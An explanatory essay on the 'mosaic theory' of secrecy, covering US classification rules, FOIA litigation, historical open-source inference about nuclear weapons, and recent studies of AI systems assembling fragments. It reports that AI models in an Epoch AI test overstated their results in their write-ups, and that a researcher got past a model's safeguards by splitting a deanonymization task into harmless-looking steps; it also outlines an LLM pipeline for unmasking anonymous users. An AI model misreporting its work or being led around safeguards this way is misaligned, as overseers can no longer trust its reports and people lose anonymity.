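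The merged list links a type of drone to a place. This link concerns military operations, and the officer can describe the damage an enemy could do with it, by watching the runway to learn when the drones take off or by attacking them on the ground. Neither original list reveals the link, because the payroll list doesn't mention drones and the training list doesn't mention airfields. The air force may therefore classify the merged list.

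If the training list had the heading "Crews for the drones at Northfield", it would already reveal the association by itself, and merging the lists would add nothing that this rule could protect. If the location is sensitive, the air force should have classified the training list itself. If the merged list instead showed only that crews at one airfield had missed most of their courses, the association would be new and perhaps embarrassing, but the list would stay unclassified unless an official could describe how it would damage national security.

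Even when both conditions hold, the compilation rule lets officials classify only the merged list, and it does not require them to. The payroll list and the training list stay unclassified, and an official who wants to classify either one needs a reason that applies to that list.

This leaves a gap, since anyone who obtains both original lists can merge them. If the air force has already published one, it has a strong motive to withhold the other. But it would then be arguing that a single item is sensitive in light of what is already public, as officials could under Reagan's order and as the CIA did in Halperin. To support that argument, it would have to explain what the remaining list adds, which classifying the merged version doesn't do.

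### How the argument reaches a FOIA request

Under FOIA, an agency must release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and agencies can use the mosaic theory under three of them. Exemption 1 covers records that an agency has properly classified under an executive order. If someone requested the merged list in the example, the agency would invoke this exemption, and a court would have to decide whether the list satisfied section 1.7(e). The agency would still have to release any part it could reasonably separate from the secret information, a duty known as segregability.

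Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. In both Halperin and Sims the CIA relied on the 1947 law about sources and methods, so it had to show only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to expose a source or method, not that the records were classified. A court could accept that a fragment would expose one indirectly.

Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records whose release would cause a listed harm, such as interfering with an investigation or exposing a confidential informant. An agency might argue that a list of interview dates, harmless to most readers, would show a suspect how far the investigators had got. After the September 2001 attacks, the government used this exemption and similar reasoning to withhold the names of people it had detained.

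### Why judges defer

An agency usually defends a refusal with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an official explains what harm disclosure could do. Under the test in Halperin, the agency can win without a trial if the affidavit is reasonably specific, nothing in the record contradicts it, and there is no sign of bad faith. The judge does not then inquire in detail into whether the official is right. Congress had indicated that judges should decide these cases afresh while also giving "substantial weight" to the agency's statements, but in practice judges have often deferred to the agency instead of deciding afresh. One appeals court concluded that Congress had never intended a truly fresh review of each classified document.

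Judges give several reasons for deferring to agencies. They lack training in intelligence, and they see only a few of the thousands of documents the agency sees. They also worry about leaks. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit said that when judges read fewer classified documents, a leak is less likely and its source is easier to trace. The mosaic theory particularly strengthens the argument from expertise, because a judge seldom knows what other information a document could be combined with.

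A requester faces the same problem with less access to information. To contradict an affidavit about a mosaic, they would need to know what an adversary already has and what the withheld record would add. Even experts rarely succeed. The Department of Justice lists people whose opinions courts have given little or no weight, including a retired admiral, a retired CIA historian and a former ambassador who had personally prepared some of the disputed records. As of 2004, only one decision under Exemption 1 had found that an agency acted in bad faith, and the appeals court later withdrew it.

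Courts also defer to agencies' arguments about sequences of figures. When a requester sought information about the CIA's budget, a court accepted the agency's judgement that releasing it, alongside what was already public, would give adversaries "too much trend information". An analyst who can see several years' totals can look for a sudden rise and try to work out what the agency bought.

Courts let an agency cite unofficial public knowledge to argue that a record would complete the picture, but they hold requesters to a stricter standard. Under a test from 1990, a requester who argues that withheld information is already public must point to an official disclosure that matches it and is as specific. Press reports and memoirs by former officials do not count. In one case, a court let the CIA withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala even though the agency's part in the 1954 coup there was the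 subject of extensive public information and speculation.

This makes some sense because official confirmation is better evidence than a rumour, as the Fourth Circuit had already noted in Marchetti's case. But a foreign service that is 60 per cent sure of something learns a good deal when the CIA confirms it, while one that is 99 per cent sure learns almost nothing, and the test treats the two cases alike.

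## Where have courts and critics set limits to it?

Even judges who rule against the government in mosaic cases usually accept that harmless facts can add up to something dangerous. They object to blanket withholding, in which an agency refuses to release a whole class of information without examining each item. Agencies have a serious argument for this practice, which is that releasing nine records and withholding the tenth shows an adversary which one matters. Since the attacks of September 2001, judges have had to decide when an agency may withhold the whole class.

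### Closed deportation hearings

Ten days after the attacks, the chief US immigration judge, Michael Creppy, ordered his colleagues to close every deportation hearing in what the Department of Justice called "special interest" cases. These involved people the department thought might have links to terrorism or know something about it. No relatives, visitors or reporters could attend, and court staff could not confirm that a case was on the schedule. Newspapers sued in Michigan and New Jersey, arguing that the First Amendment required the government to justify closing each hearing separately.

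Becker (2002), in *North Jersey Media Group, Inc. v. Ashcroft*, wrote for two of the three Third Circuit judges who heard the appeal. The government's evidence came from Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, who stated that how one person entered the country might reveal nothing important, but that the same information about everyone in these cases would show a terrorist group "what works and what doesn't". At oral argument, the government's lawyer offered a hypothetical in which none of thirty terrorists had managed to enter through Philadelphia and all thirty had managed to enter through New York. A reporter at one hearing would learn one person's route, but a group that followed all the hearings would learn which city to use.

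Watson also opposed deciding case by case which hearings to close. He thought closing only some could reveal which activities the government found suspicious, and that judges knew too little about national security to recognise when an isolated fact was sensitive.

The Third Circuit agreed with the government. To decide whether the public has a right to attend a proceeding, US courts ask whether such proceedings have historically been open and whether openness plays a significant positive role in them. Becker found the history of open deportation hearings too short and inconsistent. He also weighed the security risks of openness against its benefits and doubted that it did more good than harm in these cases. He admitted that Watson's fears were "to some degree speculative", since nobody had concrete evidence that closed hearings had prevented an attack or would do so. The newspapers objected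 that speculation was not enough to override a constitutional right. Becker replied that this standard applied only if they had such a right. He had found that they did not, partly because of the same fears.

Judge Scirica dissented, though he thought the government was probably right that terrorists could use even a detainee's name as part of a mosaic. In his view, the government could explain this to an immigration judge in private, and the judge could defer substantially to the government's experts and keep everything secret, including the reasons for closing the hearing. He pointed out that courts already handled classified evidence in criminal trials similarly.

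The Sixth Circuit had ruled against the blanket closure in August 2002, in a case that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press traces to the closed hearings of Rabih Haddad, an immigrant. The court accepted that the government had a compelling interest in closing hearings that could help terrorists evade detection. Comstock (2002), in *Statement of Barbara Comstock*, stressed this point for the Justice Department but disputed the court's conclusion that the rule was too broad. The two appeals courts therefore disagreed less about the mosaic effect than about whether the argument had to be applied to each hearing individually.

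Scirica's procedure doesn't completely answer Watson's worry, because outsiders can still see that a hearing is closed even if they never learn why. But the blanket rule had a similar weakness. It applied only to special interest cases, so anyone who learned that a hearing was closed under it could infer that the government suspected a connection to terrorism. Detainees could also initially tell people about their own hearings. The Justice Department was already judging cases individually, since it reviewed them periodically and removed the special interest label from many. It could evidently distinguish more sensitive cases from less sensitive ones, but didn't want to explain the distinction to a judge.

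### The names of the detained

A second dispute began in October 2001, when civil liberties organisations filed a FOIA request for the names of everyone detained in the investigation of the attacks, the names of their lawyers, and the dates and places of their arrest, detention and release. They cited press reports that the government was jailing people without good cause and obstructing their access to lawyers. The government eventually acknowledged holding more than 700 people on immigration charges and 134 on criminal charges. It also held an undisclosed number as material witnesses, people a judge allows the government to detain so that they will testify.

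The trial judge ordered the government to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers. She ruled that agencies could use the mosaic theory only for classified information, under Exemption 1. The government was relying on Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement records and, in her view, required it to assess each disclosure individually.

In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), a D.C. Circuit panel reversed the district judge's order by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Sentelle held that how much a court should defer to an agency depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption the agency invokes. The ruling extended this deference to unclassified records. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, judges had previously applied the law enforcement exemption to such records without citing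 any deference to agencies.

Sentelle reasoned that a complete list would give terrorists "a composite picture" of the investigation, because they knew where their own members had been. Suppose a group had four members in each of two cities, and the list included all four from one city and none from the other. The group would know which members the government had found and could give the next job to the others.

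The organisations replied that terrorists probably already knew which of their members were in custody. Sentelle answered that the court could not judge how likely this was, and that an official list would still be useful as confirmation. A group might also not know that the government had briefly detained one of its members, released him and kept watching him. Once his name was public, he would be useless as a source. The court also let the government withhold the lawyers' names, because reporters would probably contact the lawyers and reconstruct the list of clients.

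The size of the request counted against the requesters. Sentelle stressed that they wanted every name rather than "bits and pieces." In *Halperin*, the CIA had argued that one fee might complete a picture, whereas here the requesters had asked for the whole picture. The breadth of the request makes the danger easier to believe, but it is a reason to withhold the complete list, not necessarily every name on it. The rule on classification by compilation makes the same distinction between a collection and its items.

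Judge Tatel made a similar objection in his dissent. He did not doubt that FOIA exempted some of the information, but he accused the majority of treating disclosure as all or nothing. James Reynolds, the Justice Department official who had given the main evidence, conceded that some detainees had turned out to be innocent and had no useful information. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the names of people they had never heard of. Sentelle suggested that these people might have known the hijackers or attended the same mosques. Tatel said this might be true of some, but he thought an official should say so under oath instead of leaving judges to guess.

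He also wanted the government to consider each kind of information separately. Reynolds had given no reason for withholding release dates, which would matter to the public because, together with the arrest dates, they would show how long the government had held people. A list of names also wouldn't necessarily reveal what the investigators were doing. If they had detained two people in Detroit but questioned a thousand in Chicago, terrorists who saw only the list of detainees would conclude that the investigation focused on Detroit.

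The government had already announced the names of several suspects, along with when and where it had arrested them. Its lawyers said it had chosen disclosures unlikely to harm the investigation. Tatel replied that if officials could make such choices for a press conference, they could make them for a court, if necessary in a secret affidavit. He would have sent the case back so the government could give its reasons for each detainee or each reasonably defined category of detainees.

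His solution carries some risk. If the government released only the names of people it had cleared, a terrorist group might infer that a missing member not on the list was still under suspicion. But the group would mostly learn this about people whose disappearance it had already noticed, so the list would add much less to what it knew than a full list would.

Two papers by law students took opposing sides. Anderson, in *Is There Still a "Sound Legal Basis?"* (2003), defended deference in homeland security cases as long as agencies gave at least a minimal explanation and made a reasonable attempt to separate out what they could release. Pack, in *FOIA Frustration* (2004), argued that the Bush administration was misusing exemptions that courts are supposed to read narrowly. The detainee case probably did not meet even Anderson's conditions, because the government had not explained why it withheld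 the release dates and had not distinguished the innocent detainees from the rest.

### The FBI's search slips

The clearest test of a blanket rule involved the FBI's records of how it handles FOIA requests. When FBI staff answer a request, they use a "search slip" to record the files they find and make notes on how they processed the request. Ryan Shapiro, an MIT doctoral student who had filed dozens of requests about domestic terrorism investigations, sued for these kinds of records along with a journalist, a news organisation and a nonprofit. The FBI refused under a policy that, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later described it, covered all search slips and processing notes from the past 25 years that concerned requests for investigative files.

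The policy addressed a real mosaic problem. In a few narrowly defined situations, FOIA allows the FBI to treat sensitive records as though the act did not apply to them, to avoid revealing that they exist. Suppose Ann and Ben each ask for their files, and the FBI tells both that it has nothing to release. It has no file on Ann, but it is secretly investigating Ben. Both then ask for their search slips. Ann's is blank, so the FBI could safely release it, but Ben's lists a file. If the FBI released Ann's slip and withheld Ben's, Ben could work out that the FBI had a file on him. The FBI therefore refused all requests for search slips.

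Judge Randolph Moss rejected this policy in January 2016. The Department of Justice's summary of his decision, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016), quotes him as writing that the question was whether FOIA permitted the FBI's solution, not "the existence or the gravity of the problem". He concluded that it did not, because Congress had allowed secrecy about certain sensitive records but not about the routine work of answering requests. He also declined to recognise a new doctrine similar to the mosaic theory but "far more expansive in scope".

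The FBI's argument went further than the usual mosaic argument, in which an agency claims that the record it is withholding could help complete a sensitive picture. Ann's blank slip could not do this. The FBI wanted to withhold it only so that its refusal to Ben would look routine. By that reasoning, an agency could withhold any harmless record to disguise the withholding of a dangerous one, and it would never have to release anything.

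The FBI then made a narrower argument and largely succeeded. In March 2017, Moss allowed it to withhold particular slips under the part of Exemption 7 that protects investigative methods. According to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), he found that the slips were "part of a complex mosaic" about continuing operations in one of the FBI's domestic terrorism priorities, which had drawn a huge number of requests. The FBI only had to explain logically how releasing the slips might create a risk that someone would evade the law, a burden Moss called modest. He also read the secret parts of the FBI's evidence. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, described the result as permission to withhold such records case by case.

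This approach doesn't entirely solve Ben's problem, because the FBI's refusals will stand out again if it releases most slips. The FBI can reduce this risk by withholding all the slips on a subject where it can show a danger, so that one refusal reveals little about any individual. The subject has to be broad enough to hide the sensitive cases but narrow enough for the FBI to justify withholding every slip.

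Shapiro brought a separate lawsuit over records of Operation Mosaic, the FBI's test of what people could piece together from its FOIA releases. A trial judge ruled for the FBI in 2018. In December 2019, the D.C. Circuit reversed much of that decision in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. It found only that the FBI had not adequately explained its search, and did not rule on the mosaic theory or the FBI's blanket policy.

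Much of Shapiro's evidence came from a search slip that the FBI had given him, although the judges thought the FBI might have been entitled to withhold it. The slip listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to his request, but the FBI later told him it had no records for him because the files were either irrelevant or destroyed. The D.C. Circuit wanted to know why the FBI had decided that files it first marked as responsive were irrelevant, which explanation applied to the files whose numbers it had redacted, and how it knew that the others no longer existed. Without the slip, Shapiro would have had no list of files to ask about. The FBI had been refusing to release such documents to anyone for fear of a mosaic, but they were also a way to check whether it was obeying the law.

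### What FOIA requires of an agency

Segregability, the duty to release whatever an agency can reasonably separate from exempt material, is the most direct limit on blanket withholding. In law enforcement cases, an agency may justify withholding by category instead of record by record. But as Tatel explained in his dissent from Sentelle's opinion, a court must be able to see a rational link between the kind of record and the predicted harm. He thought the government could probably justify a category of detainees who had provided information, since terrorists might threaten them, but that a category of all detainees was too broad because it included people who had no information to give.

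Courts can also require an itemised index, usually called a Vaughn index after a 1973 case. The agency lists each document or passage it is withholding, with the exemption and the reason. The index gives the requester something specific to challenge, but a detailed one can reveal new fragments of information. An entry reading "report from a source inside the embassy, 3 March" might reveal more than some of the documents do. Agencies therefore have a reason to keep the descriptions vague, which makes them less useful to the requester.

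A judge can get around this by reading the withheld records in private, but doing so helps less in a mosaic case than in an ordinary one, because the records don't show what else an adversary knows. It would help more if the agency also gave the judge a secret affidavit identifying the other fragments and the conclusion they would support together. Tatel suggested such affidavits for the detainees and their lawyers.

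In 2016 Congress added a foreseeable harm standard. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. However, the standard does not override Exemption 3, on which the CIA relied in both *Halperin* and *Sims*.

How much the standard limits the mosaic theory elsewhere depends on what judges accept as foresight. Nearly any record might help an adversary when combined with other information, so an official who writes only that has not predicted a particular harm. The official would be predicting one if the affidavit explained that two airfields were already public knowledge, that the record would identify the third, and that an enemy could then work out a supply route.

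### Can anyone refute a mosaic claim?

In his 2005 study, Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies make claims nobody can falsify, which encourages them to claim too much. If an adversary exploits a release, the agency was right, and if nothing happens, it can say that the adversary is hiding its success, as a CIA official suggested in *Halperin*. The agency can also make its case however much is already public, because the next fragment might prompt an analyst to start looking when little is known, or complete the picture when a lot is.

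In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen called the New Jersey deportation case perhaps the most egregious use of the theory. He was particularly struck that the court had let the government close all the special interest hearings instead of looking at the issues in each one.

The government's best reply is that judges see less than intelligence officers do, which is also the reason judges give for deferring. What an adversary already knows is often secret, so an official may have good grounds for a claim that nobody outside the agency can test. But if the official cannot name, even to a judge in private, any of the other fragments an adversary could combine with the disclosure, the agency is guessing too, and its expertise is a weaker reason to defer.

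In his 2010 essay, Jaffer was concerned that governments use the theory to withhold information, silence people and collect private information, and that each use leaves them knowing more than the public. This is especially troubling when the withheld records concern the government's own conduct. The organisations that asked for the detainees' names wanted to know whether officials were breaking the law, and those officials' own department decided which names to release.

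The government can answer that an agency can correct a wrongful refusal later but can't undo a release. When the danger is grave and the evidence uncertain, this is a good reason to wait, as long as waiting does little harm. In the detainee case, it may have done a lot. By June 2002, a year before the appeals court ruled, only 74 of the more than 700 people held on immigration charges were still in custody, and the government had deported many of the others. Releasing their names later could have helped establish how officials had treated them, but it would have come too late to help them find lawyers.

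## How well can people and AI systems assemble open fragments?

In most mosaic cases, judges had to rely on an official's word for what an adversary could infer. A small amount of better evidence comes from a few people who have worked out closely guarded facts from public material, and from researchers who have recently begun to measure how well AI systems can do it. AI systems are already good at matching fragments to one of a known set of possibilities, such as finding out who wrote a series of anonymous posts, and they can do it cheaply. They have done much worse at recovering a method that nobody has described to them, which is what a rival would have to do to copy an AI company's secret technique.

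### Three physicists at Livermore

The most careful test of how well people can assemble open fragments was the Nth Country Experiment at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked two physicists with new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The name refers to the unknown number of countries that might follow the first four in acquiring such weapons. Another young physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

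According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but had to avoid classified information. The rules also allowed them to communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed whether they were on the right track. This was sensible, since an expert's reaction can be as useful a fragment as a published paper.

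The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. They learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on roughly the scale of Hiroshima.

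Several things had helped them. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs. They also knew from the start that the task was possible, unlike the scientists who built the first bombs, and they worked inside a weapons laboratory. Their report discusses possible security leaks they noticed in the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers have blacked out the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much any leaks helped.

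The experiment may have made the task look harder than it was, because the physicists chose the more difficult of two types of weapon. They did so partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. Two critics of the experiment said a real government might care more about quick results.

Building a weapon also takes much more than a design. The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier. Frank argued that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints, although many people after the Second World War believed that a spy could pass on the secret of the bomb on a few sheets of paper.

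When the Department of Energy released the records, its reviewers removed even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had used. Anyone could read those publications separately, but the list would show which works in a very large literature were worth reading. The reviewers relied on the law about nuclear secrets rather than the rule for classifying compilations, though the reasoning is much the same. The government did not classify the fact that the physicists used only open sources or the fact that they succeeded. From these two facts, any country considering such a project can learn that it can be done.

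### A metal picked from share prices

Armen Alchian needed much less time to work out which metal a new hydrogen bomb would use as fuel. In the early 1950s he was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and his colleague Herman Kahn had refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the makers of a few candidate metals in a government yearbook, which took him about ten minutes, and asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen steeply while the others had barely moved, and lithium was the right answer. Alchian circulated a memo, but the head of RAND told him to suppress it, and it is now lost.

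Alchian's accounts of the case, given decades later, do not quite match the price records. In one, the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and he wrote the memo in January, before a successful test in February. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, concluded that the test was probably the one of 1 March 1954 and looked up the prices in old newspapers. The shares hit a low of $3.50 in mid-September 1953 and ended the year at $5.125. They reached $8.875 on the last trading day before the test and did not pass $13 until three weeks after it. If Alchian wrote the memo in early January, the shares had risen by a little under half since September, much less than he remembered. He may have written it later than he thought, or on weaker evidence.

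Newhard still considers the inference sound. Over all of 1954 the shares gained 461 per cent, while those of three companies that made other candidate metals gained 61 to 64 per cent. He thinks the rise before the test suggests that inside information had reached the market. If so, Alchian was relying on investors who had already done much of the assembling.

The case is less impressive as a feat of inference, though. The magazine *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that hydrogen bombs might use lithium, so investors could have bet on it without a leak. In the month of the test, another of the companies gained about 20 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the Lithium Corporation. Alchian also remembered starting with only four or five candidates, so a random guess would have had at least a one in five chance of being right.

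### A journalist and a gap in the journals

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, spent months in the late 1970s using published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to try to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. When *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, prepared to print his article in 1979, the government sued to stop it, arguing that the law protected such information even if Morland had put it together from public sources. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that wouldn't work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur containing much of the same information. The magazine then published the article.

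Morland's case is the best evidence that an assembler needn't be an expert. But unlike the physicists at Livermore, he could question experts and see how they reacted. Through the lawsuit, the government also confirmed that Morland was close to the truth, which readers could not have learned from the article alone.

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from a gap in published research that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and when he looked through foreign journals for responses, he found that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He wrote to Stalin that spring to urge a Soviet programme. Noticing such a gap requires knowing what the journals should contain, and few people were better placed to notice it than Flyorov. The Soviet leadership may not have learned much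 from his letter, however, because its spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

### The FBI's unpublished test

In a 1982 article, William Webster, then director of the FBI, wrote that the bureau had reviewed material it had already released under FOIA and found that innocuous information from different releases could be combined. He said the combination might offer clues to who the bureau's informants were or how far an investigation had got. The judge quotes Webster's article in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, a 2018 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Williams, who wrote the later appeal decision, notes that Webster called the exercise, Operation Mosaic, a "test".

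Finding possible clues is much easier than identifying an informant, and the quoted passage contains no claim that anyone correctly identified one. The reviewers also worked for the organisation that held records of who the informants were. If they knew an informant's identity, they could easily have recognised a clue that an outsider would have missed. Ryan Shapiro, who sued for the records, described the operation as partly a public relations effort, meant to help the FBI win limits on FOIA after Congress strengthened it in 1974.

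Gradecki (2016) requested the same records in *Operation Mosaic*, writing that the test's results and details had never been public. The FBI replied that it had no responsive documents. Until someone finds the records, nobody outside the FBI can check what happened, and the test remains weak evidence about how often assembling open fragments works.

### Successes are easier to remember

All these cases are successes. An analyst who spends a year on a wrong theory seldom publishes it, so nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed. If twenty economists had each picked one of four metals at random, about five would have been right, and any of those five might have told the story as a success. The Livermore experiment is better evidence because the laboratory set the task before anyone knew the outcome, but it was a single trial with carefully chosen physicists.

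All the cases except the FBI's test also concern nuclear weapons. An outsider can check part of a guess about a weapon by calculation, because the laws of physics are the same in every country. The physicists at Livermore could also draw on two decades of published research. Checking a guess about an AI company's training method, however, usually requires training a model.

The historical cases show that skilled and patient people can sometimes assemble a secret from open sources, but they provide little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Officials need at least a rough estimate of that success rate before they claim that a particular release would reveal a secret when combined with what is already public.

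### Hints scattered through training data

AI systems are easier to study than people, because a researcher can give them hundreds of secrets to find and count the failures as well as the successes. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a language model could put hints together simply by training on them. The safety concern was that a developer might remove a dangerous fact from a model's training data but leave scattered evidence from which the model could work it out.

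Researchers gave code names to five cities. Paris, for example, became "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 approximate distances and directions between each hidden city and known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that no single example would reveal the answer. Afterwards they asked the model questions such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. It could often answer, even though it could no longer see the examples and did not write out any reasoning. Ten separately trained copies consistently did better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

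This ability was unreliable. In another task, the models failed to infer certain mathematical functions from examples of their results. GPT-4, a larger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted.

The experiment also used far more fragments than most mosaics do. A person with a globe could find Paris from three accurate distances, whereas the model trained on thousands. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it was instead shown up to 200 examples and asked to answer without reasoning. Newer systems can reason at length and search the web for fragments on their own, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can assemble.

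### Naming anonymous people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested those newer abilities by asking AI systems to identify who wrote anonymous posts. One post might reveal that its writer lives in Texas, and another that the same person works on databases. Neither detail is enough to identify the writer, but enough details of this kind can do so when combined.

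The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask people who were truly anonymous. An AI model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and links but left in details such as employers and interests. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify each person from the summary. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess about the rest.

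They also built a system that compares two large collections of profiles. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts.
2. A search program finds the most similar profiles in the other collection.
3. A language model reasons about the best candidates and picks the likeliest match.
4. The system estimates its confidence in the match and makes no guess if this is too low.

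Most of the improvement came from the third step, reasoning. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of guesses were right, search alone matched 4.4 per cent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. Adding reasoning raised this to 45.1 per cent. An older method that does not use language models matched 0.1 per cent.

| Task | People correctly identified | Share of guesses that were right |
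|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, by an agent searching the web | 67% | 90% |
| Two groups of Reddit users, by an agent searching the web | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews, by an agent searching the web | 27% (9 of 33) | 82% |
| Hacker News users, by matching LinkedIn profiles | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users, by matching posts in different film communities | 2.8% | 99% |

The scientists' interviews are the closest of these to a disclosure by an AI developer. Anthropic had published 125 interviews about how scientists use AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that discussed their past research, and it named 11. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them. Li had earlier identified six people from the same collection by splitting the work into steps that each looked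 harmless, so that the AI model's safeguards would not stop it. The safeguards could miss what the steps added up to, just as a reviewer who checks a document one sentence at a time can miss what the sentences reveal together.

The success rates probably overstate how well the system would identify people who are trying to hide. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page has not been careful to stay anonymous, and may have revealed more in their posts than a cautious person would. In most of the matching experiments, everyone also had a true match in the other collection. If many people had none, more of the system's guesses would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge these biases but argue that a well-calibrated attacker should not make wrong guesses more often about ordinary users.

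The agent's cost may matter more than its success rate. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification of a Hacker News user. Lermen and colleagues believe that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person. People have stayed anonymous online partly because nobody thought identifying an ordinary person was worth that much effort.

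Some redactions by AI developers, such as Anthropic's removal of organisations' names from its October 2026 incident report, also depend on the assumption that nobody will take the trouble to work out what was removed. Developers can no longer assume this. Lermen and colleagues did not test whether organisations can be identified, which may be easier or harder than identifying a programmer.

### Finding the sentence that gives a secret away

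A developer could use the same kinds of system to check a document before releasing it. In the 2025 study by Rollings and Oard at the University of Maryland, AI systems had to choose a sentence whose removal would stop a question-answering system from finding a secret. The obvious rule of removing a sentence that contains the answer achieved only 34 to 38 per cent of the protection possible from removing one sentence.

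GPT-4o was asked to name one sentence that supported its answer. Removing that sentence stopped it from answering in 54 per cent of the cases where removing a single sentence could have worked. Rollings and Oard considered this no better than choosing at random. In 94 per cent of its own cases, a system designed for this kind of question picked a sentence whose removal worked, but that figure measures protection only against the same system.

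Rollings and Oard's second experiment used a database of simple facts, mostly about subjects such as films and music, instead of prose. They chose 150 facts as secrets, treated two thirds of the rest as public and one third as awaiting review, and asked three AI systems to infer each secret. For example, a secret might be that Jack Lemmon won an award for best actor. The database might show that he had the lead role in *The Apartment*, and that *The Apartment* won the award for best lead actor. Either fact alone reveals little about the secret, but the two together are enough to infer it.

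All three systems could already infer 21 of the 150 secrets from the public facts. None of them could infer another 46, even with the facts under review. For 35 more, removing any single fact under review made no difference. Withholding one fact made the remaining 48, about a third of the total, harder for at least one system to infer.

Even in those cases the effect was often small. Each system ranked the true secret against 100 false statements and scored 1 if it put the secret first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on. The strongest system averaged 0.395 across all 150 secrets. Removing the most helpful fact for each secret lowered this average by only 0.012, or about 3 per cent. The weakest system's average fell by about a fifth. A strong assembler can often reach the same conclusion another way, so losing a single fragment tends to matter less.

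This is some of the only direct evidence on how much a single fragment adds, and it comes from trivia. When Rollings and Oard chose secrets that clustered around the same people and things, as real secrets probably do, the number of secrets that removing one fact could help protect rose from 48 to 72. A different system also became the best at inferring them. A developer whose secrets mostly concern one new model might therefore gain more from withholding a fact than the first set of results suggests.

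The system that was worst at inferring secrets was the best at choosing which facts to remove to protect them from the strongest system. Its choices achieved 77 per cent of the protection that the strongest system could have achieved against itself. Developers should therefore not assume that the most capable model available is the best reviewer. Rollings and Oard do not guarantee protection against systems they did not test, including future ones.

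### Rebuilding a withheld training method

In almost all these AI tests, the answer already existed somewhere the system could find or recognise it. Paris is a well-known city, and the Hacker News users had LinkedIn pages. An AI company's unpublished training method may not be on any list of candidates. To rebuild it, an assembler would have to think of the right idea, turn it into working code and run experiments to see whether it helps.

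Epoch AI, a research group, tested a similar ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

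Since these models could not reinvent such a method unaided, withholding it probably still protects it from a rival who relies mainly on AI. A published hint could raise that rival's chances substantially, because those chances are low without one.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method, not whether they could piece one together, so its results do not show how much a hint would help. A rival might know that the method exists, roughly how large its gain is and which part of training it changes. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give the same models the same task with and without one of these facts and compare how much of the gain they recovered.

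The newer models did not fully solve the task, which suggests that knowing about a method may not be enough to make it work. Frank made a similar point about blueprints. But the models may have remembered only part of the method, and a real rival would have human researchers and perhaps a budget thousands of times larger. The percentages will also go out of date quickly, because each generation of models has different abilities and more recent methods in its training data.

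Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness a few months earlier, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. A related post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, notes that agents have made progress on narrower tasks where success is easy to verify.

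Two papers are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, AI will help a rival most once the rival knows what to try. Agents could write the code and measure whether a model improved, but people would still have to supply much of the judgement about which idea to pursue. A developer that publishes the general idea behind a method and withholds only the engineering details may then be withholding the part that a rival's agents could most easily work out.

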